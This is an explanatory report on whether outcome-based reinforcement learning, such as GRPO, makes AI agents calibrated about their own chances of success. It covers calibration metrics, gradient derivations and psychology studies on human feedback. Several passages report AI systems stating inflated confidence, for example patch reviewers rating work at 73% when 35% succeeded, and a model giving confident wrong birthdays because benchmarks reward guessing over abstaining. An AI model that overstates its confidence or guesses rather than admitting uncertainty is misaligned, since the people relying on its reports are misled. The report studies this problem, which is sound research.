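# Does outcome feedback during training make AI agents calibrated about their own success?

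## What it means for an agent to be calibrated about its own success

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. When asked, it can estimate its chance of completing a task. The agent is calibrated about its own success if it completes 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. Developers train agents largely by having them attempt tasks, checking the results and reinforcing whatever worked, so a trained agent has received feedback on a huge number of successes and failures. This feedback might teach it to judge its own chances well, but whether it does has to be tested. The evidence is hard to interpret without clear definitions, because researchers use "confidence" to mean several different things and measure its quality in ways that can give conflicting results.

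### How agents learn from outcomes

A developer first pretrains a neural network by adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. NVIDIA (2026) reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* that it pretrained a 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and complete tasks. NVIDIA first had its model imitate curated examples, then applied reinforcement learning across reasoning, coding and agent environments, and finally trained it to match more than ten specialised teacher models. A program runs the trained model as an agent by giving it a task, then repeatedly executing the commands it writes and returning the output as new text, until the model submits its work or exhausts its budget.

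Reinforcement learning samples attempts from the model and makes the ones with high rewards more likely. The reward can come from a second model that imitates human preferences between responses, or from an automatic check of the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the automatic kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), for example, the check compared answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. An outcome reward of this kind depends on whether the attempt succeeds, and anything the model writes about its chances of success doesn't affect it.

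DeepSeek's algorithm was group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and these attempts form a group. Each attempt *i* receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes its advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

DeepSeek-R1's training used groups of 16 attempts. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an attempt shares that attempt's advantage, so training strengthens or weakens a remark such as "this should work" along with the code around it. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal. *Smaller Models are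 Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) tries to fix this weakness.

### Measuring the quality of a prediction

Suppose an agent attempts *N* tasks. For task *i* it states a probability $p_i$, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the success rate:

$$\text{Overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

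Errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure of overconfidence. An agent might estimate a 90% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and complete 35, then estimate 10% on each of another 50 and complete 15. Its average confidence and its overall success rate are both 50%, so its overconfidence is zero, although every estimate was 20 points off.

Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. It sorts the predictions into *M* bins of similar confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the bins, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

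$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The agent just described has an ECE of 0.20. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that ECE can combine overconfidence and underconfidence in one number, because the formula drops the sign of each gap. ECE also depends on where the analyst sets the bin boundaries.

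An agent can have a perfect ECE without being able to tell an easy task from a hopeless one. That ability is discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^+ > p^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^+ = p^-)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidences, so it stays the same if the model inflates them all by the same amount, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

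The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the average squared distance between prediction and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits Murphy, writing in 1973, with splitting it into three parts, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Let the agent state $p_k$ on a share $w_k$ of the tasks, and let a fraction $q_k$ of those succeed. The expected squared error within that group is $q_k(p_k-1)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2$, which rearranges to $(p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. The first piece is the gap between statement and reality. The second is the unpredictability left inside the group, and averaged over all groups it equals $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$,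 where $\bar{y}$ is the overall success rate, minus the spread of the $q_k$ around $\bar{y}$. So:

$$\text{Brier} = C - R + U$$

Here $C = \sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$ is the calibration term, $R = \sum_k w_k (\bar{y} - q_k)^2$ is the resolution, and $U = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ is the base-rate uncertainty.

The calibration term, which many authors call reliability, is a penalty that is zero at best. Resolution rewards the agent for sorting tasks into groups with different success rates. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on how often the agent succeeds, and it equals the score of an agent that always states its average success rate.

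### Two agents, and one that always writes 100%

Two imaginary agents each attempt 100 tasks and complete 35. Agent A estimates a 35% chance of success on every task. Agent B estimates 80% on 40 tasks, of which it completes 30, and 20% on the other 60, of which it completes 5.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | +0.09 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.009 |
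| Resolution | 0 | 0.107 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every task the same probability of success. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes the same pattern in sports, where a constant forecast at the base rate has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Agent B is too optimistic, since the tasks it rates at 80% succeed 75% of the time and those it rates at 20% succeed about 8% of the time. It is still much more useful than Agent A. If each success earns 1 and each failure costs 1, a client relying on Agent A declines all the work and earns nothing, while a client relying on Agent B accepts the 40 tasks rated at 80% and earns 20. Agent B's optimism is also easily corrected. Anyone with a record of its results can replace 80% with 75% and 20% with 8%,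 which lowers its Brier score to 0.12. Relabelling can't help Agent A because it would still give every task the same probability.

Resolution and AUROC usually move together, but they aren't the same quantity. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes an extreme case, a predictor that is certain and wrong every time. Its resolution is the highest possible because its predictions completely separate successes from failures, but its AUROC is 0 because it ranks every failure above every success.

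A third agent, which writes 100% for every task, causes more trouble for studies of training. All its predictions fall in one bin, where the gap is 1 minus the success rate, so its ECE and its Brier score both equal its error rate. If it succeeds on 35 of 100 tasks, both are 0.65. If training then raises its success rate to 90% and it still writes 100%, both drop to 0.10, and someone looking only at those figures would report a large improvement in calibration. AUROC stays at 0.5 throughout, because the agent's predictions still don't distinguish the tasks it will fail from the ones it will complete.

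*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found a strong negative correlation between accuracy and ECE in reasoning models. It attributes this to overconfidence, since high confidence happens to fit where accuracy is high. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a plain correctness reward on a modified set of HotpotQA questions. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the trained model's error rate and Brier score were also 0.37, and its AUROC had slipped from 0.54 to 0.50. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have almost exactly these figures. We can therefore conclude little from a fall in ECE after training without also looking at accuracy and AUROC.

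### Before, during and after an attempt

An agent can estimate its chances of success before it starts, while it works, or once it has something to submit. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the estimated quantity in all three cases as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information available at that point. In the paper's coding experiments, the early estimate came from an agent that could read the repository but couldn't run or change anything. Estimates during the work came at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and the late estimate came from an agent looking at the finished patch. The estimating agent was a separate copy of the model, so "its own success" is slightly loose here. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the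 working model itself to estimate its chances after every tool call.

An estimate requested before an attempt may actually be made after it. A reasoning model produces a long hidden chain of thought before it replies, and on a short programming task it can solve the whole problem there before writing its estimate. Barkan and colleagues dealt with this by setting the reasoning budget to zero on their short tasks.

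Calibrated estimates can change a lot during an attempt, but their average across tasks can't drift. Agent A's 35% could be a calibrated estimate before it starts any of the 100 tasks. Halfway through, it might find 40 tasks going well and 60 going badly, and revise its estimates to 75% and 8% respectively. The weighted average is still about 35%. If an agent's average confidence rises during its attempts, some of its early or late estimates were miscalibrated.

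### Four things called confidence

In the plainest sense, a model's confidence is the probability it writes out, called verbalized confidence. This is available for any task, and users and other programs in the pipeline see it.

Token confidence is the probability that the network assigned to the words of its answer. This is easy to interpret for a multiple-choice letter but not for a software patch, because thousands of different patches may be correct and the probability of one exact wording is little guide to whether it works. Even for short answers, token confidence can depend heavily on the text that precedes the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer and its verbalized confidence fixed and measured token probabilities with different preceding text. Replacing a bare question with the prompt that had produced the answer raised the average token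 score from 0.15 to 0.73 and its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.76. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the choice of context reversed whether verbalized or token confidence looked better by ECE.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traced confidence information to the position just after the answer, from which it travels to the position where the model writes its confidence as a number. The activations can therefore contain information about likely success even if the written number doesn't reflect it well.

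An agent's choices also imply an estimate of its chance of success. An agent that gains *G* from success and loses *L* from failure, and aims to maximize its expected gain, should attempt a task only if it estimates its chance of success to be at least *L*/(*G* + *L*). Accepting a contract where the gain and loss are equal implies an estimate of at least 50%, and accepting one where the loss is 99 times the gain implies at least 99%. The inference fails if the agent is averse to risk or ignores the stakes.

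*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared all four on one set of factual multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer every question. When the researchers let it abstain and advised caution, it abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its token confidence in the earlier round predicted which ones. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. The researchers also altered the activations of a second model, Gemma 3 27B. Its abstention rate was 66.5% when they pushed its confidence down and 7.0% when they pushed it up. Verbalized confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token confidence did, but adding it to token confidence improved predictions of abstention. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes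 a similar pattern.

However, models' choices don't always match their stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 on a set of very hard questions. The models abstained about equally often at every penalty and lost many points as a result. But Barkan and colleagues found that models accepted or declined paid work roughly as their stated probabilities would recommend. Having to give a probability alongside each decision may have contributed to this. A result about one kind of confidence shouldn't be assumed to hold for another without a test.

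### What 70% means once the answer exists

Before an attempt, an agent's probability of success is roughly the share of repeated tries at the task that would succeed. Models generate tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one try and fail on the next. If it succeeds on 5 of 16 tries, its chance of success on that task is about 31%. A GRPO group, which is a set of tries at the same task, in effect estimates this rate from a small sample.

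Once an agent has finished a patch, the patch either passes the hidden tests or doesn't, so the objective probability of success is 0 or 1, as Damani and colleagues note in a footnote. The agent can still be uncertain because it has limited information and limited capacity to check its work. If it gives 70% at this stage, it is claiming that seven in ten of the finished answers it rates at 70% are right. A reviewer who has run the tests will put the same patch at 0% or 100%, and both the agent and the reviewer can be calibrated. The right confidence in a finished answer depends on what information the judge has, so a calibration result means little without a statement of what the agent could see.

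### Delegating, stopping and calling a human

People want these numbers mostly to decide whether to give an agent a task, whether to let it continue, and whether a human should check the result. Sometimes these decisions need only discrimination. Suppose a team has time to review 60 of the 100 patches from the earlier example. With Agent B, the team reviews the 60 low-rated patches, leaving 10 bad ones among the other 40. With Agent A, it has to choose at random, and about 26 bad patches go unreviewed.

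Other versions require the probability itself to be accurate. If a good patch earns 1 and a bad one loses 3.5, shipping without review is profitable only when the chance of success is above 78%. Agent B's estimate of 80% is above that threshold, but its actual success rate is 75%, so shipping all 40 patches earns 30 and loses 35. Larger errors in the estimate lead to larger losses. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calculates the loss from trusting a model that gives odds of 19 to 1 but is right 70% of the time. Someone who stakes 19 dollars to win 1 loses an average of 5 dollars per bet. The decision to stop mid-task similarly depends on weighing the resources needed for the remaining steps against the current chance that they will lead to success.

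Such thresholds are risky with current agents. Kaddour and colleagues' GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers gave patches an average 73% chance of working when only 35% worked, so a rule that accepts any patch rated above 70% would accept many failures. Buyers also can't look up how well calibrated a model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks in each but no measurement of calibration.

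## The argument that training on outcomes should produce calibration

The expectation that an agent trained on outcomes will come to know how often it succeeds rests on four premises:

1. Training exposes the agent to a vast record of its own successes and failures.
2. Predicting its own success accurately helps the agent earn reward.
3. Training strengthens whatever earns reward.
4. What the agent learns about its chances governs what it states about them.

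If all four were fully true, an agent's stated confidence should move towards its true success rate during training. Each is partly true, but a reward based only on outcomes has little effect on how an agent states its confidence.

### What the training record contains

Training produces a record of outcomes, but the model is never shown it. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) trained agents to write database queries. The agents received the query results and error messages, but only the training algorithm received the outcome reward. In this setup, outcomes affect the model only by changing its parameters, so what it can learn from them depends on how the algorithm turns outcomes into updates.

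GRPO subtracts out the group's success rate, which is the information that matters most for calibration. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the attempts in a group succeed. Each success then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. Weighted by their shares of the group, the successes contribute $+\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and the failures $-\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which sum to zero. Anything that all the attempts have in common therefore gets no net push. If a model opens all 16 attempts with "I have a 90% chance of solving this", the pushes on that sentence cancel (in versions of GRPO that weight every token equally), whether 2 of the attempts succeed or 14, even though the success rate is the number the model should have stated. GRPO also ignores groups in which every attempt fails, which are the clearest sign of a hopeless task.

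Other algorithms also subtract a baseline. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes policy gradient methods as raising the probability of actions with above-average expected reward and lowering the probability of the rest. The average is the reward the model would earn on average from the same point. Subtracting it makes learning less noisy and means that the model learns from the part of each outcome that was hard to predict.

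### What accurate self-prediction earns

Under the usual grading scheme, a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so knowing its chance of being right doesn't help an agent decide whether to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a scheme, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, compared with 0 for "I don't know", so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software patches work.

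Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on the tests that developers use to compare models, but an outcome-only reward in training has the same form. The pressure to guess is weaker in training than the proof might suggest, though. Under GRPO, an attempt that ends in "I don't know" is penalized only if another attempt in its group succeeds. Fifteen random guesses at a birthday include the right one about 4% of the time, so training will rarely penalize abstaining on the questions where the model knows least.

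An agent can also guess without overstating its confidence. If it submits its best guess and adds "I'm 20% sure," it still gets full marks when the guess is right. The grading scheme therefore rewards answering when the agent should abstain, but it doesn't reward claiming high confidence in the answer.

Predicting its own success can help an agent earn reward during an attempt. A coding agent that has written a fix must decide whether to submit it or keep working, and it will succeed more often if it recognises and replaces broken patches. In Zhu's multi-turn setting, an agent could likewise end an episode early if it was confident in its query. But these decisions only require the agent to compare its options. The coding agent has to judge whether its current patch is more likely to pass than what it would have after further work, and adding 20 percentage points to both estimates doesn't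 change the decision. Reward can therefore improve how well an agent ranks its options without constraining its overall level of confidence. The agent can also make these decisions without stating how confident it is.

### Confidence stated after the answer

Suppose a model receives a task $x$, writes an answer $y$ and then writes a confidence $c$. The automatic check evaluates only $y$, so nothing the model writes afterwards, including $c$, can change the reward.

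A policy gradient algorithm multiplies the advantage $A(y)$ by the direction in parameter space that makes each sampled token more likely. Write $\pi_\theta(c \mid x,y)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ states confidence $c$ after this answer. Averaged over everything the model might state, the contribution of the confidence tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x,y)\bigr] = A(y)\sum_c \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(c \mid x,y) = A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x,y) = 0$$

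The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible statements add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its Spinning Up course on reinforcement learning, proves more generally that rewards that come before an action contribute nothing to the expected gradient for that action. GRPO's advantage also depends on the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, but these depend only on the answers, so the result still holds.

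A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose the answer is wrong, its advantage is −0.6, and the model would state its confidence as "90%" four times in five and "50%" one time in five. When it writes "90%", the update lowers the internal score for "90%" by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. When it writes "50%", the update makes "50%" less likely, which raises the score for "90%" by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The fall happens four times as often as the rise but is a quarter of the size, so on average the score doesn't change and the model's overconfidence in the wrong answer isn't corrected. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, likewise observe that a correctness reward doesn't depend on confidence and does nothing to suppress confident errors.

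Zhu argues that outcome-only training makes agents' self-assessments worse. After seeing the result of a query, the agents wrote 1 if they thought it was correct and 0 if they thought it was wrong. In Zhu's account, when an agent honestly writes 0 on an attempt that fails, the attempt's negative advantage teaches the agent to stop flagging errors. When an agent wrongly writes 0 on an attempt that succeeds, the positive advantage teaches it to doubt its successes.

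Both statements are correct about a single sampled attempt, but they leave out the failed attempts that the agent didn't flag. Those attempts also have a negative advantage, so training on them makes "no error" less likely and an error flag more likely. If the flag is the last thing the agent writes, the derivation above applies and the two effects cancel in expectation. The same holds for successes.

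The claim can hold when a flag affects what the agent does next. In a multi-turn task, an agent that writes "this looks wrong" after its second query may go on to revise it. If agents tend to throw away good queries after flagging them, reward will discourage flags, including honest ones. If they tend to repair bad queries, reward will encourage honest flags, the opposite of what Zhu describes. The claim would also hold if a grader read the whole response and marked down answers that expressed doubt, but then the reward would no longer be outcome-only. Zhu's results fit the view that the reward has no consistent effect on flags, since the share of answers flagged as wrong that were actually correct fell from 54% to 44% in one model and rose from 19% to 37% in another. That share can rise simply because the agent makes fewer errors to flag.

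### Why stated confidence drifts anyway

Even when the expected gradient on the confidence tokens is zero, training can move stated confidence in ways that don't depend on its accuracy. The same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence, so updates that improve answers can also alter the confidence. If training strengthens an assertive style of reasoning because it solves more problems, the model may carry that style into its statements about itself. Many training recipes also penalise departures from the starting model, which pulls the confidence back towards its original level.

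Sampling noise also causes drift. The cancellation holds on average, but real training draws a limited number of attempts, and a rare statement that appears once in a group gets an update that nothing offsets. These updates can change how varied a model's choices are even when the reward is unrelated to those choices. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) simulated a model with two options under GRPO without clipping, using rewards unrelated to its choice. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, grew only if the model started with a sufficiently strong preference for one option.

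Clipping has a more systematic effect on entropy. GRPO and its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), often make several updates from one batch of attempts. Clipping keeps the model from changing too much by removing the reward for further movement once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set proportion, commonly 20%. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on random rewards to isolate the effect of clipping. With both limits at 20%, the limit on increases lowered entropy more than the limit on decreases raised it, so entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models.

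The effect depends on how unevenly trained language models spread probability across tokens. Park and colleagues found that at the start of one run, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of the positions the model visited. In a freshly initialised model, which spreads probability almost evenly, random rewards left entropy roughly constant. To test the effect in a realistic optimiser, where all tokens share parameters, they copied a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after one update and changed only the clipping rule for the next. The two clipping limits again pushed entropy in opposite directions.

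Once the model has written its answer, the reward is as unrelated to the confidence number it chooses as a random reward would be. Ordinary clipping will therefore probably make the model write the number it already writes most often, such as 95%, even more frequently, regardless of its success rate. Fan and colleagues found that stated confidences already cluster on a handful of values in a base model with no reinforcement learning, and that GRPO doesn't spread them out.

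### Confidence stated before the attempt

The zero-gradient result does not hold when the model states its confidence first, because the reward then depends on what the model does afterwards. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has a 50-50 chance each morning of jogging or going to work early. Facts from before the decision don't change those odds, but learning that the person went to work early shows that they didn't jog. Similarly, a later success can carry information about an earlier statement.

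Let $s(c)$ be the success rate of attempts at a given task that follow the statement $c$. The expected reward $J$ and its gradient with respect to $z_c$, the internal score from which the model computes the probability of stating $c$, are

$$J = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\,s(c), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_c} = \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\,\bigl(s(c) - J\bigr)$$

Training makes a statement more likely if the attempts that follow it succeed more often than average for that task. The formula doesn't include the gap between $c$ and $s(c)$. Suppose a model writes "90%" on half of its attempts at a task and succeeds on 40% of those, and writes "30%" on the other half and succeeds on 35%. The first statement is off by 50 points and the second by 5, but training makes the first more likely.

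A statement can affect later success because a language model conditions what it writes on what it has already written. Writing "90%" might lead it to commit to one approach, and writing "30%" might lead it to check its work more carefully. If caution helps more, training will favour pessimism, again whether or not the pessimism is accurate. If the number doesn't affect the work, $s(c)$ is the same for every statement and the expected push is zero.

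Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) test this case in *Confidence Before Answering*. They had Qwen2.5 models state their confidence before answering and trained some of them on mathematics with a reward for accuracy alone. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 44% to 52%, and its ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.46. When a model is overconfident almost everywhere, its average stated confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, so this model's confidence barely changed, from about 96% to 98%. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on code, which its training didn't cover, fell from 64% to 35%, and its ECE rose from 0.30 to 0.56. This implies that its average confidence fell only from about 94% to 91%.

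### Putting all the probability on one response

A different argument holds that outcome-only training must produce overconfidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, consider a single task and suppose that the model can spread its probability over possible responses in any way at all. The expected reward is the total probability of the correct responses:

$$J = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} p(y)$$

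Here $\mathcal{Y}^+$ is the set of correct responses. Because $J$ is linear in the probabilities, it reaches its maximum when one correct response has a probability of 1. Ma and colleagues conclude that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single response unless the objective includes a term that rewards entropy.

This claim is too strong. They concede in the appendix to their paper that every distribution that uses only correct responses earns the same reward. If a problem has three correct solutions, giving them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% earns the same reward as giving one of them 100%. Maximising reward therefore allows collapse but doesn't require it, and factors such as noise and clipping determine which of these distributions training produces. The proposition also applies only if training reaches the maximum, which may not happen on hard tasks.

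Complete collapse wouldn't make the model overconfident on the task in question, because at the maximum it always answers correctly and 100% is the right confidence. To explain overconfidence, Ma and colleagues add that a network's scores vary continuously with its input, so near-certainty on one problem carries over to similar problems. Correctness can change abruptly between similar problems, so the model may be nearly certain of a wrong response. This step is plausible, but it concerns how models generalise and doesn't follow from the proposition.

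The probability that collapses is also a token confidence, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in one response, so the proposition has little bearing on stated confidence. In the example with three solutions, the model is certain to succeed, yet its most likely response has a probability of only 50%. Conversely, a fully collapsed model might always write the same response, ending with "I'm 60% sure", but collapse wouldn't determine which number it states.

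### From what the agent learns to what it states

Training on outcomes could still give a model useful information about its chances of success, which it might then express, though the link to stated confidence is indirect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes experiments that altered the activations just before a model's answer, which directly produce the answer's first token. The changes had no effect on the model's stated confidence, although they should have if that confidence came directly from the answer's token probabilities. The model seems to compute its stated confidence from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, so making a model more certain of its answers needn't make it state higher confidence.

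This finding doesn't rule out the original argument. A model that learns to check its work will earn more reward, and better checking might also improve the evaluation it bases its stated confidence on. Any gain would be a by-product and would be easier to see in discrimination than in calibration. A model that notices more of its mistakes can get better at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right, while still being overconfident about all of them.

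The strongest case of outcome feedback producing a prediction of success is the value function that the training algorithm PPO trains alongside the language model. Bereket and Leskovec define the value of a state as the expected reward from following the current policy from that point on. If success earns 1 and failure 0, this is the agent's probability of success given everything it has done so far. Developers usually train the value function by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that follow, which in this setting is the Brier score. The value function learns from every attempt, including those on tasks where the agent always fails, and can produce an estimate at any point in an attempt.

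The argument works for the value function, because it is trained on the record and its training rewards accurate prediction. But its estimate is separate from what the language model writes. The algorithm subtracts the estimate from the reward to compute advantages, the language model doesn't receive it as text, and developers normally discard the value function when training ends. GRPO has no value function and uses the group average instead to save computation. If a value function shares layers with the language model, training it could shape the activations from which the model computes its stated confidence, but nothing in the reward makes the model use those activations to state its confidence.

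The argument also has some force where an agent may decline tasks. Suppose success scores +1, failure −1 and declining 0. An agent with probability $p$ of success then scores $2p - 1$ on average by accepting, so accepting is better than declining only if $p$ exceeds 50%. This is the $t = 50\%$ case of a scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, in which the model is instructed to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and loses $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer.

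Here self-knowledge directly increases reward, so training can teach it. If the agent accepts with probability $a$, the gradient on its internal score for accepting is $a(1-a)(2p-1)$. This is positive when the chance of success $p$ is above 50% and negative when it is below, so with enough training the agent accepts nearly all tasks of the first kind, whether the chance is 55% or 95%, and declines nearly all of the second. For the same $a$, the gradient is nine times as large at 95% as at 55%, so an agent partway through training may accept the likelier task more readily, but this difference fades as both acceptance rates approach 100%. The agent eventually learns only whether its chance of success is above or below 50%, although varying the stakes from task to task would test other thresholds, and averaging over enough of them gives a proper scoring rule. Even an agent that accepts and declines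 perfectly could report 99% confidence on every task it accepts, because its reward depends only on the choice and the result.

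## What people learn from seeing their own results

Psychologists have tested since the 1950s whether people's confidence becomes more accurate when they find out whether they succeeded. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) distinguishes three kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback tells someone whether a particular judgment was right. Calibration feedback, a form of performance feedback, compares someone's stated probabilities with their results over many judgments. It might show that they were right on only 70% of the answers they rated at 90%. Task information, which the paper calls environmental feedback, is knowledge about the subject, such as the fact that pneumonia patients often have a high fever. An outcome-only reward most resembles outcome feedback.

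### Seeing only the outcomes

In theory, outcome feedback should help people become calibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems about when a coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, would expect to be calibrated. Without outcome feedback, such a person expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. Tasks of one kind usually aren't independent, because success on one is evidence about the others.

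Suppose someone starts a 100-question quiz without knowing whether it is an easy one, on which they would get 80% right, or a hard one, on which they would get 40%. If the two are equally likely, they should estimate a 60% chance of getting the first question right. Someone who never sees a result has no reason to change that estimate, which will be about 20 points too low or too high. Someone who sees each result can usually tell within 20 questions which quiz it is.

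Seeing their own results doesn't reliably make people less overconfident. Stone and Opel describe two earlier experiments with opposite results. Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard, and told half of them how they had done. On the next 30 questions, those who hadn't seen their results were overconfident, while those who had seen them leaned slightly towards underconfidence. Stankov and Crawford gave people outcome feedback on a vocabulary test, and their overconfidence rose. Stone and Opel suggest that outcomes reduce overconfidence when they give people an accurate picture of how they are doing. The surprising failures in the first experiment gave people that picture, whereas the people taking the vocabulary test presumably thought they were doing better than they were.

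*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports two experiments with 518 adults in total. About half received feedback after every trial of a perceptual task. The feedback improved their calibration and reduced response bias, a general preference for one answer over another. But it didn't improve their performance on the task or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, even after seven days of training. Haddara and Rahnev conclude that feedback helped by letting people adjust their strategies rather than by directly reinforcing good responses.

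Other experiments found no lasting benefit. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another which of two urban areas had the larger population and how confident they were. One group was told after each answer whether it was right and saw its percentage correct after each block of questions, but its calibration didn't improve. In *Improvements to visual working memory performance with practice and feedback*, confidence was closer to accuracy in the group that received feedback, but only in sessions that included the feedback, and the advantage had disappeared by the final test. *A metacognitive approach to the study of motion-induced duration biases* reports that people didn't use feedback on 32 practice trials to calibrate their confidence.

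Predicting one's own results may still help with learning the task. In *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, 40 people learned to press a button at a target interval after a tone. Before seeing each result, they predicted their error and rated their confidence in the prediction. Those whose confidence better matched the precision of their predictions learned the interval faster. A simulated learner showed the same pattern, which fits the premise that accurate self-prediction helps a learner earn reward. The participants' predictions and confidence also improved over time, but part of this may be an artefact, because they tended to place their predictions near the middle of the scale early on, when they knew little about the target.

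### Comparing one's confidence with one's results

Calibration feedback has worked better than outcomes alone. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered 200 two-option general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and gave a probability that each answer was right. After each session, the researchers showed them a graph and several scores comparing their probabilities with their results, and discussed these with them for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with three sessions. The two experiments trained only 24 people in total. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

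Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) infer from the speed of this learning that people made simple adjustments to the probabilities they reported. In this view, people can already sense to some extent which of their answers are right, and they go wrong mainly when turning that feeling into a number. Someone who learns that their 90% answers are right 70% of the time can write 70% next time. Like the relabelling that would correct Agent B in the earlier example, this doesn't require a better sense of which answers are wrong, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees didn't improve at discrimination.

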